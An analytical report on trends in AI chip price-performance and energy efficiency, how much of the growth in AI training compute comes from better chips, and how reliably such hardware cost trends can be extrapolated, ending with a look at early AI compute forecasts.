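A smaller part of the rise came from the H20 leaving the market. Nvidia designed this slower GPU to comply with US limits on exports to China, and it offers a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. It accounted for 10 percent of spending in late 2024 and none in late 2025. Without it, average performance per dollar in late 2024 would have been 9 percent higher, and the measured growth after that would have been smaller.

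Epoch measures performance as operations per second times the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 16,000 trillion either way. The weighting is meant to stop a chip from looking better just because it uses shorter numbers.

The adjustment works less well for Nvidia's B300, which is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers:

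8-bit score: 4,500 trillion × 8 = 36,000 trillion

4-bit score: 14,000 trillion × 4 = 56,000 trillion

Epoch seems to use the higher score for the GB300, which combines this GPU with an Nvidia CPU. It rates the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, but the 8-bit score would make it only about 120 times. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in late 2025, so the choice of score affects the overall trend. Refitting the trend to Epoch's published quarterly figures, with the GB300 at its 8-bit score, gives growth of about 40 percent a year instead of 49. The higher rate applies only to buyers who can use 4-bit arithmetic.

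Prices are not fully comparable either. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own data centers, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the GB300, but the advantage would probably be smaller for an outside customer. The v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up only 5 percent of spending in late 2025. If spending shifts further toward such chips, measured performance per dollar will rise even without technical progress.

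### Has price-performance sped up?

Longer records mostly show slower growth. Epoch AI's earlier study covered 470 GPUs, including many made for games. Its later work found a 30 percent yearly gain for leading AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate uses launch prices that are not adjusted for inflation.

| Chips | Period | Performance per dollar, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
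| 470 GPUs, 32-bit speed | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Leading AI chips | deep learning era | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Nvidia data-center GPUs, 16-bit speed | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

An older Epoch figure of about 37 percent a year still circulates, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, now shows only the 49 percent figure. The methods also differ. For one comparison of leading GPUs, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, which includes the cost of the surrounding hardware. The newer estimate uses only the price of the chips or modules when people bought them.

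Part of the remaining difference comes from adjusting for inflation. Without the adjustment, Epoch's recent figure falls from 49 to 45 percent, close to the 41 percent for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007. The bottom of Epoch's confidence interval, 36 percent, is also within the range of the longer records. Three years of data with one big change of chip generation are not enough to show that progress has sped up, and 30 to 40 percent a year seems a safer summary of the long-run trend.

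At that rate, the price of a given amount of AI computing falls by 23 to 29 percent a year, about twice as fast as quality-adjusted desktop processor prices fell in the 2010s. Epoch's data end in 2025, before most of the recent rise in memory prices, which could slow the decline.

### Performance per watt

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the operations per joule of leading AI chips rose 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. Google's 2025 TPU is 29 times as efficient as its 2017 TPU. The gain is half as large if both chips use 16-bit numbers, which is equivalent to doubling every 2.1 years.

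*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of storing AI-generated content, gives the energy that three Nvidia GPUs need for a trillion 16-bit operations:

| GPU | Year | Joules per trillion operations | Time to halve since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | 1.2 years |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 2.6 years |

Nvidia introduced matrix units between the first two chips. After that, efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years, the same pace that Koomey and Naffziger found for computers in general since 2000. Three chips are thin evidence, but they suggest that much of the rapid improvement in AI chips came from a change that Nvidia can't repeat. Measured in each chip's shortest number format, energy per operation fell 42 percent a year rather than 31 percent, so shorter numbers have hidden some of the slowdown.

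Nvidia's launch prices have risen faster than its chips' power use, so performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer that hardware makes up a growing share of the cost of computing, relative to electricity.

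## How much of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips?

Better chips account for roughly a fifth of the growth in the computing power used to train leading AI models. Most of the rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. The total computing power that companies buy has grown more slowly, so the same improvement in chips accounts for a larger share of that growth, around two fifths.

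### Two identities

Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. It is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × training time

For example, suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100s for 45 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it often has to wait for data or for other chips, so assume it averages 40 percent of that:

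30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.9 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP

For hardware that a company buys, the first two numbers multiplied together are its capacity, which also equals

capacity = spending × performance per dollar

Training compute can grow because a company spends more on chips, gets more performance per dollar, wastes less of the chips' time or trains for longer. "Better chips" here means chips with more performance per dollar.

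Because these terms multiply, so do their growth rates. If spending doubles and performance per dollar rises 40 percent, capacity grows 2 × 1.4 = 2.8-fold. That is a rise of 180 percent, not 140. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each term's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, better chips contribute

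ln 1.4 / ln 4.5 = 0.34 / 1.50 ≈ 22 percent

and everything else together grows 4.5 / 1.4 = 3.2-fold a year.

Without logarithms, the share of growth credited to better chips would depend on which term grows first. If chips improve first, they add 0.4 units to a starting 1 unit of compute, which is 11 percent of the total increase of 3.5. If the other terms grow first, better chips raise compute from 3.2 to 4.5, which is 37 percent of the increase.

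A 22 percent share of the growth can still make a large difference. Over five years, training compute would grow about 1,800-fold with better chips and 340-fold without them.

### Training compute since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. AI chips' price-performance has improved by 30 to 40 percent a year over the long run, and by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Better chips then account for these shares of the growth:

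| Growth in training compute per year | Price-performance +30% | +40% | +49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 19% | 24% | 29% |
| 5-fold | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| 6-fold | 15% | 19% | 22% |

The share is similar for a broader group of notable models. Our World in Data puts the growth in their compute at 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so better chips account for 23 percent of it if price-performance rises 40 percent a year.

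Better chips account for a larger share of the growth if "better" means faster per chip instead of per dollar. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew 62 percent a year, which is 30 percent of fivefold annual growth on a log scale. But Nvidia's launch prices rose too, so buyers paid for part of that speed.

AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than the training runs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 26 percent a year, and better chips account for a quarter of the growth in performance.

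If training compute grows fivefold a year and the machines' computing power grows 2.5-fold, the remaining factor of two each year must come from elsewhere. Using the chips more efficiently can't supply much of it, because going from 40 to 100 percent of peak speed would give only a 2.5-fold gain in total. Longer training runs, or runs that use a larger share of the machine, could supply more.

Some of the growth may also come from using lower-precision numbers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch's database counts every operation equally, whether it uses 16 bits or 8. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore roughly double its training compute on the same chips in the same time.

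Longer training runs can't keep adding to compute growth at this rate. The largest machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips were all H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, that would have taken the whole machine 72 days. Extending such a run to a full year would give a one-time fivefold increase in compute.

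### Are the estimates too high?

Most leading AI companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This limit covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage. Kaplan added that public estimates have typically been too high.

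Different methods of estimating training compute can go wrong in different ways. Epoch prefers to count operations, which it can do if it knows a model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise, it may start from the number of chips and the training time, or compare the model's test scores with those of other models. The last method overestimates compute for a company with better algorithms, because its models score well with less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

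One outside forecaster's revision shows how quickly errors build up. A common rule puts training compute at six operations for each weight and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov reconsidered an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens per weight, and now guesses 450 billion and 60:

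before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

after: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Two modest changes cut the estimate by a factor of four. The new numbers are still guesses, which Nesov chose partly to fit Anthropic's statement.

Errors of this size are common. The 90 percent intervals on Epoch's estimates extend a factor of three either way for the most reliable and a factor of 31 for the least reliable. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

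Kaplan's statement does not directly contradict the estimates for the largest models, because it covers only most Claude models. As Nesov points out, the biggest could still have used more than 10^26 operations. The seven highest estimates in the database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. The highest, about 9.4 × 10^26, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

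For the growth rate, what matters is whether the errors have changed over time. If every estimate since 2020 were three times too high, growth would still be fivefold a year. If the early estimates are right and only the latest are too high, growth has been slower:

| Error in the latest estimates | Growth per year over six years | Share from better chips (+40% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0-fold | 21% |
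| 3 times too high | 4.2-fold | 24% |
| 10 times too high | 3.4-fold | 27% |

The second case seems more likely, since companies published more about their models in 2020 than they do now. But even with a tenfold error, better chips would account for only slightly more than a quarter of the growth.

The more serious doubt is whether training compute is still growing fivefold a year. From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate rose 1.9-fold in 14 months, when fivefold yearly growth would have raised it 6.5-fold. If training compute is now growing only 1.7-fold a year, better chips could account for about 60 percent of the growth. Two uncertain estimates aren't enough to establish a slowdown, but the one-fifth share is an average since 2020 and may not hold for 2026.

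Kaplan and McCandlish both attribute much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms, which none of these identities include. By their account, training compute measures only part of AI progress.

### Computing power sold

Global sales of AI chips are better documented than secret training runs because chip companies publish their revenue. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

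Higher spending caused nearly all of the 2023 surge. The totals below are the sums of Epoch AI's estimates for each type of Nvidia AI chip. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by peak 8-bit speed.

| Nvidia AI chips | First quarter of 2023 | First quarter of 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 152,000 | 690,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Spending | $2.7 billion | $15.4 billion | 5.7-fold |
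| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 92,000 | 571,000 | 6.2-fold |

Dividing the growth in capacity by the growth in spending gives a 9 percent rise in performance per dollar. Better chips therefore accounted for only about 5 percent of the growth in capacity. One reason the share is so small is the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for export to China. Without it, performance per dollar would have risen 17 percent. These estimates assume a fixed price for each type of chip, such as $25,000 for an H100, so they don't reflect any discounts or price increases.

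Since 2024, better chips have contributed much more. If price-performance rises 40 to 49 percent a year, it accounts for 37 to 44 percent of 2.5-fold annual growth, and spending grows about 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year. Sales growth appears to have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds the change is not statistically significant. The slowdown may only be a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

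The same method works for a single supplier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip was 21 percent faster, so faster chips accounted for 28 percent of the growth and the larger number of chips accounted for the rest.

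Chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings. Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip, compared with $25,000 for an H100 alone. If those other costs don't fall as quickly as the price of computing on a chip, the computing power bought per dollar grows more slowly for a whole data center than for chips alone.

### Installed capacity and what it does

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that total installed AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, so chips less than a year old supply about 62 percent of the total (1 − 1/2.6). The estimate counts all chips sold, some of which may still be waiting for a building with enough power.

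The largest single data center has grown faster than total sales. Its computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about 3.3-fold a year. With price-performance rising 40 percent a year, the contribution of better chips depends on which quantity is growing:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 21% |
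| Capacity of the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 28% |
| Installed capacity worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 28% |
| Capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 37% |

A single training run uses very little of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the chips installed in early 2026 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations in a year. The estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is about 0.5 percent of that.

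The final training run is also a small part of what an AI company spends. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak would need 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At Colossus's $35,000 per chip, spread over four years, the hardware costs $1 an hour, so the run would cost about $70 million before electricity and buildings. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so training runs may not grow at the same rate as total compute spending, which Epoch finds is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

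### Why capacity to run agents grew faster

Jason Li of Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. The 2.6-fold figure counts only arithmetic, while the index behind the 4.6-fold figure also includes memory and the connections between chips.

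Memory matters because its bandwidth usually limits how fast a model writes its answer, which it does one token at a time. Before that, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example in which 72 linked Nvidia GPUs run a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. Reading the weights once for each token of the answer takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the GPUs, and reading each user's stored conversation data adds about half a millisecond. Processing each prompt takes about a millisecond of arithmetic, so arithmetic becomes the limit only at around 870 users.

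A new chip with faster memory can therefore serve more users than its arithmetic speed suggests. But memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 4.6 and 2.6. In the same article, Epoch found that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, yet the capacity to run models of a fixed size was growing only about as fast as arithmetic capacity. That calculation did not model the connections between chips separately, so faster connections may be an important reason the later estimate is higher.

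Better hardware accounts for most of the growth in agent capacity. If 8-bit performance per dollar rose 40 percent, spending on the installed chips grew about 1.9-fold (2.6/1.4). Better hardware then accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5, or about 60 percent of the 4.6-fold growth. This estimate is rough and covers a single year in which many buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

Actual use has grown even faster, with Google and the industry as a whole each processing about ten times as many tokens each year as the year before. More efficient models probably account for much of the difference, since a smaller model needs less computation per token.

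### What cheaper transistors add indirectly

Cheaper transistors directly explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. Even by the favorable estimate, the cost per transistor fell 9 percent a year from 28 nm to 3 nm, so a dollar bought about 10 percent more transistors each year. On a log scale, that is about 6 percent of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Most of the improvement in price-performance came from using transistors better, for example by adding matrix units and using numbers with fewer bits.

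This calculation assumes that the price of computing doesn't affect spending, but lower prices can lead companies to spend more. Suppose the amount of computing they buy rises with the square of performance per dollar. When performance per dollar rises 1.4-fold, they buy 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times as much computing and spend 1.4 times as much money. Better chips would then account for 42 percent of fivefold growth instead of 21 percent. If lower prices don't change spending, the 21 percent figure is right.

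Falling prices can't explain every rise in spending. In the year to early 2024, spending on Nvidia's AI chips grew 5.7-fold, while performance per dollar rose only 9 percent. Companies were buying the chips because they had seen from ChatGPT what the chips could be used for.

Over longer periods, the indirect effect is probably large. At the long-run rate of 33 percent a year, performance per dollar rises 72-fold in 15 years. A machine as fast as Colossus would therefore have cost about $500 billion in 2010 instead of $7 billion, which is more than any company would have spent to train a chatbot.

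Spending also improves the chips. Large sales pay for new technology nodes and for designs that are only worthwhile at high volumes. A fall in AI spending would therefore slow the growth of computing power, first because companies would buy fewer chips and later because the chips would improve more slowly.

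## How far ahead can a trend like this be extrapolated?

A forecast of transistor cost ten years ahead can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, even if the underlying trend never changes. If the trend does change, the error can be much larger.

### Forecast errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

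log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The logarithm is the natural one. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and K is the standard deviation of the noise. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks add up. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, a bad year would have no effect on later years.

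The forecast extends the past average from the latest cost. Its expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the drift, and it becomes the larger one when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, beer, solar panels and DRAM, and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper. For the other 53, they made forecasts as if from each past year, using only six years of data to estimate the drift and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

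The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond let 63 percent of each year's shock repeat in the next year. They chose that number to fit the errors, but estimates from the individual price records are lower, around 25 percent. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than forecast, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

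### A ten-year forecast for transistor cost

Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor costs, ending in the mid-2000s. The drift is −0.50, which means the cost fell 39 percent a year, and K is 0.24. The middle forecast for ten years ahead is a transistor that is e^(0.50 × 10) ≈ 148 times cheaper.

For the error band, the simple formula gives a squared error of 12.7 × K², and the repeated shocks raise it to 22.9 × K²:

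standard deviation = 0.24 × √22.9 ≈ 1.15

two standard deviations = 2.3, and e^2.3 ≈ 10

The 95 percent band therefore extends a factor of ten either way:

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Range (about 95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times cheaper | 1.2 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 12 times | 2.7 to 55 |
| 10 | 148 times | 15 to 1,480 |
| 20 | 22,000 times | 590 to 820,000 |

A factor of ten equals 4.6 years of progress at the average rate, so a forecast based on exactly the right trend could still miss the date by four or five years.

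The actual decline seems to have been slower than even this band allows. Intel's published index shows the cost of a transistor falling by a factor of only about 6 between 2004 and 2014. The comparison is loose because the index covers one company's manufacturing costs, but the most likely explanation is that the drift had changed.

DRAM is a worse case. Its drift in the same data is −0.45 and its K is 0.38, so the ten-year forecast is for prices to fall by a factor of 90, with a range from about 2 to 3,500. A gigabyte of DRAM cost more than eight times as much in November 2026 as in 2016. A forecaster in 2016 who used only the latest six years would have noticed that prices had stopped falling. But in Farmer and Lafond's tests, using more years of data (up to 16) made forecasts more accurate on average, so the usual advice would have been to give the recent years less weight.

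The error band is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. The tests include some technologies whose trends broke, but an average over 53 technologies doesn't show whether a particular trend is about to break.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that airplanes became cheaper as factories gained experience in making them. Wright's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

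cost = a × Q^(−w)

where Q is cumulative production and a is a constant. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that w is 0.849 for transistors. Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by 44 percent (2^−0.849 = 0.56).

Economists who compare the two laws use "Moore's law" for any steady percentage fall in cost over time. The two are hard to tell apart if production also grows steadily. Suppose Q grows at a constant rate r, so that Q = e^(rt). Then

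cost = a × e^(−wrt)

which is a steady yearly fall, just as in Moore's law. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For transistors, r is 0.582 (growth of 79 percent a year), so Wright's law predicts a drift of −0.849 × 0.582 = −0.494. The measured drift is −0.498.

Even irregular production doesn't help much, because a running total is smoother than its yearly additions. If factories make only as many transistors as they did the year before, the total still rises by 44 percent.

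In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such laws on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past years. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A law based only on the current year's production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A formula by Nordhaus that combines time and experience fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they left it out of the final comparison. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law.

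Lafond and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and their test favored it by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which adds another source of error.

The laws diverge when the growth of production changes. Here is what each implies for transistor cost over ten years, using Lafond and colleagues' estimates:

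| Yearly growth in production | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 times cheaper | 145 times cheaper |
| 34% | 19 times | 145 times |
| 79% (as before) | 140 times | 145 times |
| 139% | 1,300 times | 145 times |

Nagy and colleagues had almost no cases like those in the first or last row. The Second World War provides some, because American military production rose quickly and then fell, and the military bought planes and ships for reasons largely unrelated to price. In peacetime, it is hard to tell whether experience lowers prices or lower prices raise sales. A seminar summary from INET Oxford, an economics research institute, reports that experience and the passage of time each explain about half of the wartime fall in costs.

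If chips are similar to wartime products, a collapse in AI spending would slow the fall in chip costs but not stop it. However, wartime factories differ greatly from chip factories, and the even split is an average over many products.

### The cost of computing since 1850

Transistor records go back only about 60 years, so some forecasters use longer records of the cost of computing. The best-documented one is in the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers hand calculation, mechanical adding machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. It measures how many times a second a machine can do a standard set of tasks, and what that costs after inflation, including operating costs.

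The tasks changed as machines improved, from adding columns of numbers to the SPEC benchmarks, so Nordhaus linked the scores into one index. To check for a large error from the linking, he tested a modern PC on plain addition and multiplication. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked index, which is close enough for a series that spans a factor of trillions.

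His fitted rates are far from constant:

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The data before 1945 are poor. Nordhaus found 32 early technologies but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. Still, other evidence supports the view that progress was slow at first. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added numbers faster than the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator.

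AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reproduces the 2001 version of the chart and notes that its vertical axis appears to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error wouldn't change the slope, but it would make a forecast of when computing reaches a given price badly wrong.

Nordhaus wrote in 2007 that the history of computing showed "no slackening of innovation", although clock speeds had already stalled. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 using prices and SPEC scores for CPUs. Single-task speed improved more slowly after about 2005, but the total work a chip could do kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. They conclude that the cost of computing also began to fall more slowly in the mid-2010s, but that GPUs and cloud computing have kept it falling quickly.

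### Does a succession of technologies imply another successor?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the most optimistic conclusion from this history. His chart plots calculations per second per $1,000 since about 1900, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains that Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. He argues that the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, and calls this the law of accelerating returns.

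Nordhaus's data don't support a smooth curve through the whole century. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, a 10,000-fold gain in all. Nordhaus's fitted rates give about a 12-fold gain for the same period, nearly all of it after 1945. Part of the gap may come from running costs, since an adding machine's largest expense was the clerk who used it.

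The argument also rests on very few cases. Since fast progress began in the 1940s, computers have changed their basic switch only twice, from relays to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors. Microprocessors and the stacked designs on imec's roadmap still use transistors. Those two changes show that a replacement is possible, but they provide little evidence of how likely the next one is.

In Nordhaus's dates, each new technology was in working computers before the old one disappeared. Vacuum tubes appeared in 1942 and relays lasted until 1944, while transistors appeared in 1956 and tubes lasted until 1961. If that pattern holds, a replacement for the silicon transistor should be running in real computers some years before silicon stops improving. A working replacement would be much better evidence that the trend will continue than the shape of the curve is.

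Kurzweil's argument that new technologies take over as old ones slow fits the price of computing better than it fits transistors. As improvement in CPUs slowed, GPUs and other AI chips provided much of the further improvement without a new kind of switch. But as gains from features such as matrix units and shorter number formats run out, continuing that pattern will also require something new.

### Predictions that Moore's law would end

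People have predicted the end of Moore's law for almost as long as it has had a name:

| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, 1972 | physics limits chips to about 0.1 to 1 million transistors per square millimeter | wrong: Nvidia's B200 has at least 121 million |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | the law ends by 2019, with features a few atoms wide | wrong: counts kept growing, and gates are still 48 nanometers apart |
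| Robert Colwell, formerly Intel's chief chip architect, 2013 | the law ends between 2020 and 2022, mainly for economic reasons | wrong for transistor count, close for cost per transistor |
| Gordon Moore, 2015 | the law dies in the next decade or so | unclear: record GPU packages still met the two-year pace in 2024, but single dies had fallen behind |
| Jensen Huang, 2022 | the law is dead, because chips no longer get cheaper | roughly right for cost per transistor, wrong for the count in Nvidia's own GPUs |

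Hoeneisen and Mead made the clearest mistake about physics when they expected the insulation under a transistor's gate to break down if it got much thinner. Later chips avoided this by running at lower voltages and using better insulating materials.

Predictions about economics have been more accurate than warnings about transistor size, since the fall in cost per transistor did slow down. The warnings that failed were mostly about size, so their failure is not a good reason to dismiss every new warning.

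The size of atoms also limits how many transistors can fit on a flat chip. At 121 million transistors per square millimeter, each one takes up about 8,300 square nanometers. Shrinking that to one square nanometer, the area of about seven silicon atoms, would take 13 more doublings, or 39 years at one every three years. No known transistor could work at that size, so a flat layout will reach its limit sooner. Any further growth in density would have to come from stacking transistors.

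### Did the industry's target make the trend too steady?

Chip companies planned around Moore's law, so one objection is that the trend was regular because they coordinated well, and that it can't be extrapolated like a natural trend. Data on the other 52 technologies partly address this objection, since beer and industrial chemicals also became cheaper at fairly steady rates without a famous law for their producers to plan around.

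The objection does have some merit for the error band. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster usually have noisier costs. A technology with a drift of −0.50 would normally have a K of 0.3 to 0.4, depending on the fitted curve, but transistors had 0.24. Coordination could explain why transistor costs were so steady, although other causes are possible.

If so, the risk is greater than the past noise suggests, because a shared schedule can hide growing difficulty until companies start to fall behind. With a K of 0.4, the ten-year range for the decline in transistor cost widens from 15–1,480-fold to about 3–6,800-fold, which includes Intel's 6-fold decline.

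### Famous trends are the ones that lasted

Trends that stop after a few years rarely become well known or get called laws, so a collection of well-known trends makes progress look more dependable than it is.

Farmer and Lafond's data have selection bias in two ways. They collected whatever cost records they could find, and records of successful technologies are more likely to be published. They also dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, after looking at each technology's full history, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. Their results hold for a random half of the 53 technologies, but both halves went through the same selection. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their similar dataset probably has a strong sample bias.

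Selection also affects the estimated rate, because a trend usually gets its name after an unusually good run, and people then extrapolate that run's doubling time. For example, later measurements of disk density (Kryder's law) and energy efficiency (Koomey's law) found much slower progress than the rates that made those laws famous. The past rate of a named trend is therefore better treated as an optimistic case than as the middle forecast.

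## How do forecasts of AI compute use hardware trends?

Forecasters usually predict AI compute by multiplying how much companies will spend on chips by how much computing a dollar will buy. To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, they also estimate how much compute that takes and how fast better algorithms will reduce it. Forecasters represent hardware progress as a growth rate, a ceiling or both. In the forecasts old enough to check, the assumed hardware growth rate has generally been more accurate than the other assumptions.

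### OpenAI, 2018: a trend without a hardware assumption

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", compared the amounts of training compute used for well-known AI results. The largest amounts had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

OpenAI looked at the trend in total compute and did not forecast hardware separately. It attributed the trend mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

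A hardware rate would have shown how little time that left. *On AI and Compute*, a response to OpenAI, relays Ryan Carey's point that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in these projects. If compute grows tenfold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, spending has to grow 7.1-fold. Hardware worth $5 million in 2018 then becomes $1 trillion in about six years:

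$5 million × 7.1^6.2 ≈ $1 trillion

Growth did slow down. Tenfold growth a year from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, would have meant a billionfold increase by 2026. The increase from AlphaGo Zero to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 6,000-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. (AlphaGo Zero used an unusual amount of compute for its time, which is one reason this is slower than the fivefold yearly growth for language models since 2020.)

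### Cotra, 2020: price, spending and algorithms

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train an AI model with an economic impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based the compute requirement on six comparisons with biology, including one with the computation a human brain does over a lifetime. Together, these gave estimates spanning more than 20 powers of ten.

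Cotra assumed that the price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years, a 32 percent yearly gain in price-performance. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of the time on the compute requirement rather than on hardware prices.

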